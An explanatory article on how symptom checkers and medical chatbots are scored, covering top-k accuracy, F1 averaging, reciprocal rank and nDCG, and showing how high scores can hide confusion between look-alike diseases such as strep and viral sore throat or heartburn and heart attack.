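# Top-k accuracy for symptom checkers and the problem of clinically similar diseases

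## Symptom checkers and the diseases they mix up

A symptom checker is a website, app or chatbot that takes a layperson's symptoms and returns a list of diseases that could explain them. Most also give triage advice, which covers how urgently and where to seek care. Researchers sometimes call these tools "symptom assessment applications" or "self-assessment applications". People mostly use them before seeing a doctor, to find out what might be causing a symptom or whether it can wait.

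The older kind of symptom checker works like a questionnaire. The user picks a complaint or types a few words, then answers multiple-choice questions. WebMD, Mayo Clinic, Ada and Isabel have all offered one, and in 2017 Britain's NHS 111 urgent-advice service had an app from the company Babylon. *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) describes two parts of the output: a list of diseases in order of likelihood, and a recommendation, usually for urgent care, a visit to a general practitioner or self-care. Companies have disclosed little about how their programs turn answers into a ranking. Some researchers now care more about the recommendation than the list, but the familiar accuracy scores are calculated from the list.

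Since about 2023, many people have used general chatbots instead of symptom questionnaires. These chatbots run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce text of their own, and users can describe a problem in any words. OpenAI says that 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health (Weinstock, 2026, *Should I Talk to ChatGPT Like It's My Doctor?*). It has since added a dedicated space for medical records, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* Unlike a questionnaire, which makes the user answer its questions, an ordinary chatbot may produce a list of possible diagnoses from whatever the user happened to mention, and this difference matters for diagnosis.

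### From typed symptoms to a ranked list

A real conversation gives a better idea of the process than a description. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, reproduce two from a research chatbot that Google built on its Gemini model and offered to Fitbit users in the United States. One participant began by typing that they had an urgent need to pee, pain in the lower abdomen, bloating and cloudy urine. The chatbot came back with questions over four rounds. The symptoms had started three days earlier and were nearly constant. The pain was a 3 out of 10, and using the bathroom helped only for a little while. Of fever, chills, burning and more frequent urination, the participant had only the last, and they knew of nothing that would have raised their risk. The chatbot then summarised the answers and returned five possibilities, each with a sentence of explanation:

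1. Urinary tract infection
2. Interstitial cystitis, a long-term painful bladder condition
3. Bladder stones
4. Ovarian cyst
5. Dehydration

The symptom checker also advised seeing a doctor soon, because an untreated infection can reach the kidneys. The participant later reported that a health professional had diagnosed a urinary tract infection, so the top entry on the list was right. The entry for ovarian cyst began "If you are female", because no question had established the participant's sex. Interstitial cystitis, also on the list, causes the same urgency and pain, and the main evidence against it was that the symptoms had lasted only three days.

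A second participant typed "Fatigue", then "Headache", then that the fatigue had lasted about a year. The reply listed possible causes, including anaemia, thyroid disorders, diabetes, depression, poor sleep and the side effects of medicines. The participant's diagnosis was Hashimoto's disease, in which the immune system attacks the thyroid gland. The clinicians who reviewed the conversation found too little information in it to support that diagnosis or, presumably, any other.

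### Why the answer is a list

Doctors call this kind of list a differential diagnosis. It contains the diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms, usually in order of likelihood, and is a normal stage in medical reasoning. *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report from the US National Academies, describes a cycle in which clinicians gather information, form a working diagnosis, and go back for more information. The working diagnosis may be one disease or several, and clinicians narrow it as they learn more from the history, physical examination and tests. They do not wait until they are certain to start treatment, only until they are confident enough to choose the next step well. The patient's response to treatment then gives them more information about the diagnosis.

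A differential diagnosis can be treated as a set of probabilities. Willis (2026), in *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care*, gives the example of a doctor who starts with four equally likely diseases, at 25% each. The patient then mentions that the chest pain comes on with exertion, and the probabilities change to 70% for one disease and 10% for each of the others. This one detail greatly reduces the uncertainty, but there is still a 30% chance that the leading disease is the wrong one.

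Willis also works through a fuller case, of a 55-year-old man who has had discomfort in the centre of his chest while gardening. The doctor first has to consider muscle pain, acid reflux, angina (chest pain from poor blood supply to the heart) and anxiety, as well as two rarer possibilities, a spasm of the gullet and a clot in the lung. The man says the discomfort came with effort and went away with rest, which makes reflux and muscle pain less plausible. He has type 2 diabetes and a family history of heart disease, which both make a heart problem more likely. His examination and electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) are normal, but neither result rules out angina. A raised level of troponin, a protein that leaks into the blood from damaged heart muscle, finally makes a heart problem overwhelmingly likely.

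A symptom checker can ask this man about his symptoms and history, but it can't run tests. Breda and colleagues cite estimates that the clinical history alone provides the basis for 75 to 80% of diagnoses. However, some diseases, including HIV and many cancers, need laboratory work or imaging no matter how good the questions are, and Wallace and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect a symptom checker to diagnose them correctly. A single confident answer would often overstate what the symptoms support.

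Another reason to prefer a list is that the most likely disease may not be the one that matters most. *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, an article on software for clinicians, points out that a severe disease lower down the list can have grave consequences if the doctor misses it. A list keeps such a disease in view, and a doctor can use it to decide what to check next. A person at home, though, has no swab or blood test to hand and may read only the top line.

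Grading these lists requires a reference diagnosis, which is the disease that the graders treat as correct. Google's study used the diagnosis that participants said a health professional had given them. This is a sensible choice, but such diagnoses can be wrong. People misremember, illnesses develop, and Breda and colleagues cite an estimate that 10 to 15% of clinical encounters end in a diagnostic error.

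Many evaluators avoid the difficulty by replacing patients with vignettes, which are short written cases with a known reference diagnosis. One might describe a nine-year-old with a fever, a throat that became sore overnight, no cough, and swollen glands in the neck, with strep throat as the reference diagnosis. Somebody enters the case into the symptom checker as though they were the patient, and graders check whether strep throat appears in the result. But Kopka and Feufel (2026) point out in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* that clinicians mostly write such cases after the fact, with test results and examination findings that no one at home would have. The swollen glands in the example are one such finding.

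### Diseases that feel alike

Here, diseases are similar if their symptoms overlap so much that a patient's account alone often can't separate them. Many individual cases are still easy to diagnose, even between diseases that are generally hard to separate. Similarity also depends on the information available, so a nurse with a swab may easily tell apart two diseases that a chatbot can't distinguish from a patient's description.

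A sore throat is an everyday example of a symptom that similar diseases share. Viruses cause most sore throats, but group A streptococcus bacteria cause strep throat. According to *About Strep Throat*, a patient page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, strep causes roughly 10% of sore throats in adults and 30% in children. A cough, runny nose, hoarseness or pink eye suggests a virus, while fever and a sudden start fit strep better. Doctors can combine four signs into a score. At the low end, an adult with a cough, no fever, normal tonsils and no swollen glands in the neck has a 1 in 40 chance of strep (Medical Xpress, 2023). Users can easily report a cough or fever, but someone else needs to look at their tonsils and feel their glands.

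When it is unclear whether a sore throat is strep or viral, a throat swab can usually tell. The rapid test misses some infections, so the CDC tells clinicians to follow a negative result in a child with a laboratory culture. Antibiotics shorten strep throat, make it less contagious and protect children against rheumatic fever, a complication that can damage the heart, but they are the wrong treatment for a viral sore throat.

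The patient's account helps even less in telling influenza from COVID-19. The CDC's *Similarities and Differences between Flu and COVID-19* lists eleven symptoms that the two illnesses share, including fever, cough, fatigue, headache, aching muscles, and loss of taste or smell, although the last is more frequent with COVID-19. Timing can be a hint if patients know when they were infected, because flu symptoms typically appear within one to four days and COVID-19 symptoms can take up to fourteen. The CDC says nobody can tell the two apart by symptoms alone. A test can, and a combined test also detects the uncommon cases in which a patient has both. Here too the treatments differ. Influenza antivirals do not work against COVID-19, and COVID-19 drugs have to be started within five to seven days of the first symptoms.

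Confusing heartburn with a heart attack is dangerous. Heartburn is stomach acid rising into the gullet, and a heart attack is a loss of blood supply to part of the heart muscle. In Mayo Clinic's *Heartburn or heart attack?*, the cardiologist Andrew Calvin explains that they can feel the same because the brain is poor at locating pain from internal organs, and the heart, gullet and lungs all produce discomfort in roughly the same part of the chest. Heartburn usually burns, follows meals and gets worse when the person lies down, while heart pain is more often a pressure or tightness that may spread to the arm, neck or jaw. But heartburn can itself be a symptom of a heart attack. According to another Mayo Clinic patient page, *Heartburn or heart attack*, even experienced doctors cannot always tell the two apart from the history and a physical examination, which is why emergency departments test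 people with chest pain straight away. Many people have both conditions, so a long history of reflux does not rule out a heart attack. Calvin advises calling an ambulance for new or unusual chest discomfort rather than waiting to see whether an antacid helps.

Mistaking a heart attack for heartburn is much more dangerous than the reverse. A person with a heart attack who stays at home and takes an antacid may die, whereas a person with heartburn who goes to the emergency department loses an evening and takes up a bed.

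### Alike in symptoms, cause or treatment

So far, "similar" has described diseases that seem alike to the patient. Diseases can also have similar causes or treatments, and those that are similar in one way are not always similar in the others.

Heartburn and a heart attack can feel alike but are otherwise unrelated. Influenza and COVID-19 also feel alike, and both are caused by respiratory viruses, but they need different drugs. Sore throats caused by two different viruses feel alike too, but the difference in cause hardly matters because antibiotics help neither. One cause can also produce quite different illnesses. In a child under three, group A streptococcus rarely causes a typical sore throat. The infection tends to start with a thick runny nose, followed by poor appetite, irritability and a mild fever. In an older child, the same bacterium may cause a rash along with the sore throat,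 an illness called scarlet fever.

Disease categories are a poor guide for grading symptom checkers because people seldom group diseases by how they feel. For example, the scheme that Breda and colleagues use puts esophageal problems under digestive disease and blocked heart arteries under cardiovascular disease. Mistaking a heart attack for heartburn therefore counts as a distant error under this scheme, although the similar symptoms make it an easy one to make. Mistaking influenza for COVID-19 looks like a near miss by comparison, but it can still lead to the wrong drug. To test whether a system can separate similar diseases, an evaluator has to choose pairs by their symptoms, then separately assess how much harm each confusion would cause.

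### What the usual scores report

Most evaluations of symptom checkers count how often the reference diagnosis appears on the checker's list. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the reference diagnosis comes first, and top-3 accuracy is the share in which it appears among the first three. The general term is top-k accuracy, where k is the number of entries considered.

The urinary infection above counts as a success on both scores. Now suppose a man with a heart attack gets a list that reads heartburn, heart attack, muscle strain. Top-1 accuracy counts this as a failure and top-3 accuracy counts it as a success, but neither score records that heartburn was ranked first. Over a few hundred cases, the evaluator gets one percentage for each score, and neither percentage shows how often the system confused similar diseases.

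## How the accuracy scores are calculated

### Top-k accuracy

To calculate top-k accuracy, an evaluator needs one number from each test case, which is the position of the reference diagnosis on the symptom checker's list. Call this the rank, r. A reference diagnosis at the top has r = 1, and one in third place has r = 3. If it is missing from the list, the case counts as a failure for every k. With N cases in total,

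top-k accuracy = (number of cases with r ≤ k) ÷ N

Suppose a symptom checker ranks the correct diagnosis first in four of ten cases, second in two, third in one and fifth in one, and leaves it off the list in the other two. Its top-1 accuracy is 40%, its top-3 accuracy is 70% and its top-5 accuracy is 80%.

The score can only rise or stay level as k grows, because a disease among the first three entries is also among the first five. It stops rising once k reaches the length of the list. Hammoud (2024), in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Symptom Checkers*, compared six symptom checkers on 400 vignettes, then gave the same vignettes to three doctors. The doctors averaged 72.5% for top-3 and 72.9% for top-5, while Avey, a symptom checker made by Hammoud's own company, went from 87.3% to 90.0%. The doctors probably wrote short lists, and a doctor who names two diseases has no fourth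 or fifth guess to score. Top-5 accuracy therefore favours lists of five diseases over shorter ones.

Top-k accuracy has several names. Hammoud calls it M1, M3 and M5. *Rare-Disease Diagnosis on the ZebraMap Multimodal Case Report Dataset*, a study of software for diagnosing rare diseases, calls it recall@k.

Top-k accuracy became familiar through a yearly image recognition contest. Its organisers had more than a million pictures in 1,000 categories and could feasibly label only one object in each. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) gives the example of a picture labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple, where a program could not determine which of the two to name. The organisers therefore let each program make five guesses and counted the picture as correct if any of them matched the label, a measure known as top-5. They also tried top-1 error, which allows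 only one guess, and a "hierarchical" error, which gave a smaller penalty for confusing two breeds of dog than for confusing a dog with a container ship. Some evaluators now use disease classifications in a similar way. All three measures ranked the programs in the same order, and from 2012 the organisers used only top-5.

*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) attributes up to 60% of image models' errors under top-1 scoring to missing labels for other objects in the picture, since each picture had only one label.

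The same reasoning applies to diagnosis because a test case also has one recorded answer, even though the evidence may fit several. If a patient with a fever and cough has influenza, a system that lists COVID-19 first and influenza second may still have interpreted the symptoms well. The comparison is inexact because the picture really does contain an apple, whereas the patient probably doesn't have COVID-19. The ranking of symptom checkers can also change with k. Among the six that Hammoud compared, WebMD ranked fifth on top-1 accuracy and third on top-3, while K Health went from third to fifth.

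### The confusion matrix and the scores for one disease

When a top-1 answer is wrong, the evaluator may want to know which disease the system named instead. A confusion matrix records this. Each row is a true disease, each column is a disease that the system named, and each cell counts the cases. Here is an invented one for 100 patients, using only the first disease on each list:

| True disease | Named cold | Named influenza | Named strep throat | Total |
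|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 54 | 2 | 4 | 60 |
| Influenza | 12 | 18 | 0 | 30 |
| Strep throat | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 72 | 20 | 8 | 100 |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal. There are 54 + 18 + 4 = 76 of them, so top-1 accuracy is 76%.

Precision and recall for a disease come from its column and its row. The system named strep throat eight times and was right four times, which gives a precision of 4/8, or 0.50. Ten patients had strep throat and the system found four, which gives a recall of 4/10, or 0.40. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

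F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. With a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5, but F1 is only 0.18. A system therefore can't get a high F1 by naming a disease for nearly everyone, or only in the most obvious case.

| Disease | Cases | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
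| Cold | 60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Influenza | 30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Strep throat | 10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

Plain accuracy would be a poor score for a single uncommon disease. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an example with 10,000 cases, of which 100 are positive. A rule that never predicts the disease is right 99% of the time, but its recall is zero.

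Precision also depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. In another of their examples, a test finds 80% of the people who have a disease and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. If half the test cases have the disease, precision is 0.889. If one case in a thousand has it, the same test has a precision of 0.008. Serious and unusual diseases are usually far more common in vignette collections than in a random group of people with symptoms, so a user at home can't use precision on vignettes to judge how far to trust a disease the symptom checker names.

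Published confusion matrices for symptom checkers are easier to find for triage advice than for diagnoses. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* (Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues, 2022) includes a triage matrix built from a 2015 study in which 11 symptom checkers made 130 assessments of emergency vignettes. The programs advised emergency care in 103 of these assessments, less urgent professional care in 22 and self-care in 5, so recall for emergencies was 103/130, or 79%. They also advised emergency care in 64 assessments of milder vignettes, so precision was 103/167, or 62%.

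That matrix has nine cells. Hammoud's 400 vignettes cover 266 diseases, so a full matrix would have 70,756 cells, of which at most 400 could be nonzero. At least 132 of the diseases have only one vignette each, and recall for a disease with one vignette is either 0 or 1. Separate scores for each disease would need many more cases per disease to be informative.

### Three ways to average over diseases

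Most papers want one F1 for the whole system, and there are three usual ways to get it.

The macro average is the plain mean of the scores for each disease. In the example, macro-F1 is (0.82 + 0.72 + 0.44) ÷ 3 = 0.66. Strep throat counts as much as a cold, even though only a sixth as many patients had it.

The prevalence-weighted average weights each disease by its share of the test cases. Here the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and weighted F1 is 0.75. This "prevalence" describes only the test set and may differ greatly from how common the diseases are in the population.

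The micro average pools the counts for all diseases before calculating anything. The pooled counts are true positives (correct namings), false positives (a disease named for a patient who didn't have it) and false negatives (a patient's disease that the system failed to name). Then

micro-F1 = 2 × true positives ÷ (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

When each case has one true disease and one predicted disease, micro-F1 equals top-1 accuracy. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) explains that each wrong answer creates exactly two errors, a false positive for the disease the system named and a false negative for the disease the patient had. In the example, 76 correct answers and 24 wrong ones give 76 true positives, 24 false positives and 24 false negatives. Micro-precision and micro-recall are therefore both 76/100, and so is their harmonic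 mean, micro-F1. *aggmetrics* (2026), a paper on software for these calculations, points out that reporting all three conveys only one number. Weighted recall is also 0.76, because weighting each disease's recall by its number of cases amounts to counting the correct answers. A results table that lists accuracy, micro-precision, micro-recall, micro-F1 and weighted recall therefore contains only one result, though it can look thorough.

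The equality fails if the system sometimes gives no answer. If it had returned nothing in 10 of the 24 wrong cases, those 10 would still count as false negatives but no longer as false positives. Micro-precision would rise to 76/90, or 0.84, micro-recall would stay at 0.76, and micro-F1 would be 0.80. In Hammoud's study, for example, the Babylon symptom checker produced no list for 351 of the 400 vignettes.

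Macro and micro averages diverge when a system does badly on its rarer diseases. In a three-class example from Baygin and colleagues, the classes have 800, 150 and 50 cases. Accuracy and micro-F1 are both 0.890, but macro-F1 is 0.707 because F1 for the smallest class is only 0.444. Weighted F1 is 0.888, so it barely reflects the poor result on that class. Baygin and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret a multi-class F1 without knowing the averaging rule.

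Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use under the name "macro-F1". One calculates F1 for each disease and then takes the mean, as above. The other calculates F1 from the mean precision and mean recall. For the 100 patients, the first gives 0.66 and the second 0.67, but Opitz and Burst show that the difference can be as large as 0.5 and that the second formula favours systems whose errors are lopsided.

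### Precision and recall for one patient's list

Studies of symptom checkers also use precision, recall and F1 in a quite different way. They take one patient at a time and compare the diseases on the system's list with the diseases on a reference list, usually written by doctors:

- list precision = diseases on both lists ÷ diseases on the system's list
- list recall = diseases on both lists ÷ diseases on the reference list

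If the system lists three diseases for a patient, the reference list has four, and two appear on both, precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4 and F1 is 0.57. The evaluator then averages these scores over patients, which Prati and Johari call "exemplar" averaging. Because this method doesn't score each disease separately, it can't show whether the system always misses a particular one, such as strep throat.

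Often the reference list contains only one disease, the reference diagnosis. If the system lists three diseases and one of them is correct, recall is 1/1, precision is 1/3, and

F1 = 2 × 1 × 1/3 ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 0.5

If the reference diagnosis isn't on the list, precision, recall and F1 are all 0. Even if a system lists the right disease every time, its F1 can't exceed 2 ÷ (L + 1) for a list of L diseases. That limit is 0.5 for three diseases, 0.33 for five and 0.18 for ten.

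When every list has exactly three diseases, all three scores depend only on top-3 accuracy. Average recall equals it, average precision is a third of it, and F1 is half of it. The ten cases at the start of this section had a top-3 accuracy of 70%, so their list F1 would be 0.35. An F1 of 0.45 would be a poor result for a system that names one disease per patient, but here it would mean that the right disease was on the list in 90% of cases. If an evaluator enters all three listed diseases as predictions, the software's "micro-F1" will be half of top-3 accuracy instead of equal to top-1 accuracy, possibly without any warning.

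The length of the list has a large effect on these scores. In *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors* (Baker, Perov and colleagues, 2020), staff of the company Babylon tested its symptom checker on 100 vignettes, with doctors playing the patients. Each vignette had one reference disease. The symptom checker had a recall of 80.0%, a precision of 44.4% and an F1 of 57.1%. An F1 above 50% was possible because the lists were short, with about 1.8 diseases on average. Baker and colleagues add that perfect precision would be unlikely and even undesirable without test results. Changing the program's thresholds to shorten the lists raised precision and lowered recall.

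The same answers can get very different recall scores depending on whether they are compared with one disease or a whole reference list. Hammoud's study used full reference lists. Its three doctors had the main diagnosis among their first five diseases 72.9% of the time, but their average recall was 46.6% because they left out many of the other diseases on the lists. The doctors in Baker's study had a recall of 83.9%, measured against one disease. The two recall figures therefore don't show that Baker's doctors were nearly twice as good.

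Hammoud and Baker both define their scores, but papers often report "precision", "recall" and "F1" without stating which definitions they use. A reader can check whether the system could name more than one disease per patient, and whether the average is over diseases or over patients. If the paper states neither, the reader can't compare its F1 with one from another paper.

### Scores that depend on order

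Top-3 accuracy gives the same credit for first place and third place. Two other scores give more credit for a higher place.

The simpler measure is mean reciprocal rank. Each case scores 1 ÷ r, where r is the position of the reference diagnosis in the list, or 0 if that diagnosis is missing, and the evaluator takes the mean. For a list of three diseases, a case can score 1, 0.5, 0.33 or 0. Four cases, one with each score, have a mean reciprocal rank of 0.46, a top-1 accuracy of 25% and a top-3 accuracy of 75%. NIST's *Question Answering Track* describes an early use in a US government contest, where software returned up to five answers to each of 200 factual questions. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* applies the measure to lists of three possible diagnoses.

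Mean reciprocal rank can't be higher than top-k accuracy for the same lists, and the two are equal only if every hit is in first place. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, the best model's mean reciprocal rank was 0.577, and every model scored lower on this measure than on top-10 accuracy. Only the size of that gap is informative. Very different systems can also have the same mean reciprocal rank. A system that always ranks the right disease second scores 0.5, and so does one that ranks it first half the time and misses it otherwise.

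For three-item lists, mean reciprocal rank equals half of top-1 accuracy plus a sixth of top-2 accuracy plus a third of top-3 accuracy, so it adds no information when those three figures are already known.

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) can also handle a reference list that ranks several diseases by importance. Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002) designed it for search engines in *Cumulated gain-based evaluation of IR techniques*, reasoning that people are less likely to look at results further down. The evaluator gives each disease a relevance value and divides it by a discount that grows with the disease's position on the system's list. The usual discount today is log₂(position + 1), which is 1 for first place, 1.58 for second and 2 for third. Dividing the sum of the results, the discounted cumulative gain, by the sum for a perfectly ordered list gives a score between 0 and 1.

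Take a patient whose reference list is heart attack, angina, heartburn. Hammoud derives relevance from the order of the reference list, so these three would get the values 3, 2 and 1. Now suppose that the symptom checker returns them in reverse order, with heartburn first:

- the symptom checker's list: 1/1 + 2/1.58 + 3/2 = 3.76
- the perfect list: 3/1 + 2/1.58 + 1/2 = 4.76
- nDCG: 3.76 ÷ 4.76 = 0.79

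The list is in the worst possible order and still scores 0.79. Its top-1 accuracy is 0, its reciprocal rank is 0.33, and its top-3 accuracy, list precision, recall and F1 are all 1.

If the reference diagnosis is the only relevant disease, nDCG is 1 when it is ranked first, 0.63 when it is second and 0.5 when it is third, so nDCG falls more slowly than reciprocal rank. Neither score depends on which diseases the system ranked above the correct one.

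The discount also varies between papers. Järvelin and Kekäläinen's original version divides by log₂(position) from the second place onwards, so the second place is not discounted, because log₂(2) is 1. A symptom checker that swaps heart attack and angina at the top of the list would still score a perfect 1 with this version, but 0.92 with today's discount.

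## How a high score can hide two diseases being confused

In a hypothetical test, two symptom checkers diagnose the same 1,000 patients. Of these, 180 have a viral sore throat, 20 have strep throat, and the other 800 are split evenly among eight other diseases. Among those 800, each system ranks the right disease first for 720 patients and in the top three for 784. When either system is wrong about one of these patients, it always names another of the eight diseases, and these errors are spread evenly.

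System P gives the same list to everyone with either kind of sore throat, with viral sore throat first and strep second. It ranks the correct disease first for 720 + 180 = 900 of the 1,000 patients, so its top-1 accuracy is 90.0%. Its top-3 accuracy is (784 + 200) ÷ 1,000 = 98.4%, because the 20 strep patients count as successes even though the system ranks viral sore throat above strep for all of them.

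System Q tells the two apart every time. Its top-1 accuracy is 92.0%, and its top-3 accuracy is still 98.4%.

| Score | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Top-3 accuracy | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Top-1 accuracy | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Weighted F1 | 0.891 | 0.920 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.815 | 0.920 |
| Accuracy within the pair | 90% | 100% |
| Recall for strep at first place | 0% | 100% |

Top-1 accuracy differs by two points because strep patients make up 2% of the test. With 1,000 patients, chance can move a score of 90% by nearly two points either way, so a reader comparing two separate studies could easily dismiss the difference as noise.

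### What the F1 scores pick up

Each of the eight other diseases has an F1 of 0.90. System P's F1 is 0 for strep and 0.947 for viral sore throat, which it diagnoses 20 more times than it should. Strep has a weight of only 0.02 in weighted F1, so the score drops by three points. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that an extra case can also sometimes move weighted F1 in the wrong direction.

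Macro-F1 drops by more than ten points, which is a much clearer warning, but the size of the drop depends on how many diseases the test includes. The confusion lowers System P's F1 by 1.00 on strep and 0.05 on viral sore throat, and macro-F1 divides that total of 1.05 by the number of diseases. If the other 800 patients had 98 diseases instead of eight, still with an average F1 of 0.90, macro-F1 would be 0.891 for System P and 0.902 for System Q. With 250 diseases, the gap would be 0.004.

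Software can also hide the warning. System P never names strep first, so its precision for strep is 0 ÷ 0. Baygin and colleagues list this as undefined, although F1 calculated from the counts is 0. A program that skipped strep for this reason would average F1 over the other nine diseases and report a macro-F1 of 0.905.

Even a low macro-F1 doesn't show which classes a model handles badly. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example in which 80 of 100 answers are correct but the smallest class has a recall of 50%. Macro recall is 74.4%, which shows that recall is uneven across classes, but a reader needs the results for each class to see which ones are low.

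### Finding the group without ordering it

The same thing can happen with any group of k or fewer similar diseases. If the system lists the whole group among its first k entries whenever a patient has one of them, every such patient counts as a success, whatever the order within the group. A system that always put strep above viral sore throat would also have a top-3 accuracy of 98.4%, although its top-1 accuracy would be only 74.0%.

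Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2015) prove in *Loss Functions for Top-k Error* that a classifier achieves the best possible top-k score if its first k entries are the k most probable answers, in any order.

A system that lists two kinds of sore throat for a patient with a sore throat has at least identified the right group of diseases, which is still useful. Whether the score can reveal confusion within that group depends on k. *Streptococcal Pharyngitis* (Hamilton and McCrea, 2024), a review for family doctors, lists viral respiratory infections, glandular fever and COVID-19 as the main alternatives to strep. With strep, that makes four diseases. A list of three must omit at least one, so top-3 accuracy can detect a bad choice, but a list of five can include all four.

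This pattern also appears in real results. *Towards Explainable Conversational AI for Early Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2025) reports perfect top-1 accuracy for 11 of 14 conditions. The other three, malaria, hepatitis B and viral fever, scored lower because they share fever, fatigue and headache with many other illnesses, but all three had a top-3 accuracy of 100%.

### When the symptoms don't settle the question

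A good argument for top-k accuracy is that symptoms may not be enough to identify the disease. Suppose a set of symptoms means disease A 60% of the time and disease B 40% of the time. A system that always answers A will be right for 60% of these patients. If it answers A for only a share q of them, chosen without further information, and B for the rest, it will be right for 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) of them, which is highest when q = 1. So no system can exceed 60% top-1 accuracy on these patients without further information, but a list of both diseases will always include the correct one.

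The best possible top-k accuracy for a given set of symptoms is the sum of the k largest disease probabilities. Lorieul, Joly and Shasha (2021), in *Classification Under Ambiguity*, call the error remaining at k = 1 irreducible and point out that a system can reduce it only by giving more than one answer. A low top-1 score may therefore reflect missing information, in which case a list is more honest than a single answer.

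Sore throats come close to the 60/40 case. For a patient with all four signs in the Centor score, which doctors use to assess sore throats, Hamilton and McCrea give the chance of strep as 57%, and *Molecular Diagnostics for Group A Streptococcal Pharyngitis* gives 55.7%. A doctor who diagnosed strep in all these patients without a swab would be wrong more than 40% of the time. The chance is 21 to 38% with two or three signs, and 7 to 12% with none or one.

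How common each disease is also affects the order. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, in the form

odds after hearing the symptoms = odds before × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more often one disease produces those symptoms than the other. In the example, the odds before are 180 to 20, or 9 to 1 in favour of a viral sore throat. If both diseases produce the reported symptoms equally often, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1. A system that ranks by probability will then put viral sore throat first for every one of the 200 patients. It will never put the rarer look-alike first unless the symptoms are more than nine times as common in strep.

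That threshold changes with age. The CDC estimates that strep causes 5 to 15% of sore throats in adults and 20 to 30% in children. If we ignore the less common causes, an adult's symptoms would have to favour strep by a factor of between 6 and 19 for it to rank first, and a child's by a factor of between 2 and 4. A symptom checker could therefore be right to rank strep first for a child and second for an adult with the same symptoms.

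System P may therefore rank perfectly and still have no useful information about the throat. If it put strep first for a random 10% of the 200 patients, it would be right for about 164 of them instead of 180, and its top-1 accuracy would fall to 88.4%. Never naming the rarer disease first gives such a system a higher top-1 accuracy. System Q must have had more information, perhaps a swab result, or else a very unusual set of patients.

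The mix of test cases matters as much as the mix in the population. If the evaluator had included 100 patients with each kind of sore throat, System P would have had a top-1 accuracy of 82.0% against 92.0% for System Q, so the same fault would have lowered its accuracy by ten points instead of two. Opitz shows that macro recall is the accuracy a system would have if every disease were equally common. System P's macro recall is therefore 0.82 in the original test too. Top-3 accuracy is 98.4% with either mix.

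### What happens after the list

The defence is convincing when somebody will test for the diseases on the list. A doctor who sees "viral sore throat, strep throat" can take a swab, and the order hardly matters. According to *Diagnostic accuracy of a rapid nucleic acid test*, the plan for a study of saliva tests, the usual rapid test detects 86% of strep cases in children and correctly clears 95% of children without strep. If those figures applied to the 200 patients here, swabbing all of them would find about 17 of the 20 strep cases and wrongly flag nine of the other 180 patients.

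Lorieul and colleagues base the list's length on the same consideration, since confirming each possible diagnosis may take one or more specialised tests. They also argue against a fixed length, which is too long for clear cases and can be too short for ambiguous ones. Suppose one patient's most likely diseases have probabilities of 96%, 2%, 1% and 1%, and another's have probabilities of 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%. Listing two diseases for each patient would include the right one 98% and 55% of the time, an average of 76.5%. Listing one for the first patient and three for the second would include it 96% and 80% of the time, an average of 88%, with the same four entries in total. Their rule lists every disease whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

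The defence is much weaker for someone at home who reads the first line and acts on it. All 20 strep patients who use System P see a viral sore throat at the top, and some of them will wait for it to pass. The harm is usually small, at least in the United States, where Hamilton and McCrea describe strep as mostly self-limiting. They report complications such as abscesses in about 1% of patients, and about 0.5 cases of rheumatic fever per 100,000 people a year. Rheumatic fever is more common in the Pacific Islands, though, and 50 to 70% of the people who get it develop heart disease.

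Every number in the table, including the 98.4%, would stay the same if the 180 patients had heartburn and the 20 had heart attacks, and System P listed heartburn first and heart attack second for all of them. But the 20 people having a heart attack would be shown heartburn as the most likely explanation. A doctor with an electrocardiogram could still use that list safely, but a person deciding whether to take an antacid or call an ambulance might not be able to.

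Always putting the more serious disease first would not solve the problem. Hamilton and McCrea report that 60% or more of adults who seek care for a sore throat get antibiotics, though far fewer have strep. A symptom checker that put strep first for everyone would probably add to the unnecessary prescriptions.

### Harmless errors count as much as dangerous ones

Exact scoring also has the opposite fault of treating a harmless near-miss as a complete failure. Suppose that in 30 of its 80 errors among the other diseases, System P names one mild viral illness instead of another, and both need only rest and fluids. Each of these errors lowers top-1 accuracy as much as showing "viral" to a strep patient.

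A developer who wants a better score has reason to fix the harmless errors first. Doing so would raise System P to 93.0%, above System Q's 92.0%, but System P would still never put strep first. In *H-DDx*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that the ranking of real systems can depend heavily on how near-misses are scored. One medical language model ranked 20th of 22 on top-5 accuracy but second when a diagnosis from the same branch of a disease classification earned partial credit. Partial credit alone would not help with strep, because a rule lenient enough to give credit for confusing one viral illness with another might also give credit for mistaking strep for a viral sore throat.

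### Scores that show the confusion

An evaluator can add several measures to a top-k score, and they reveal different things.

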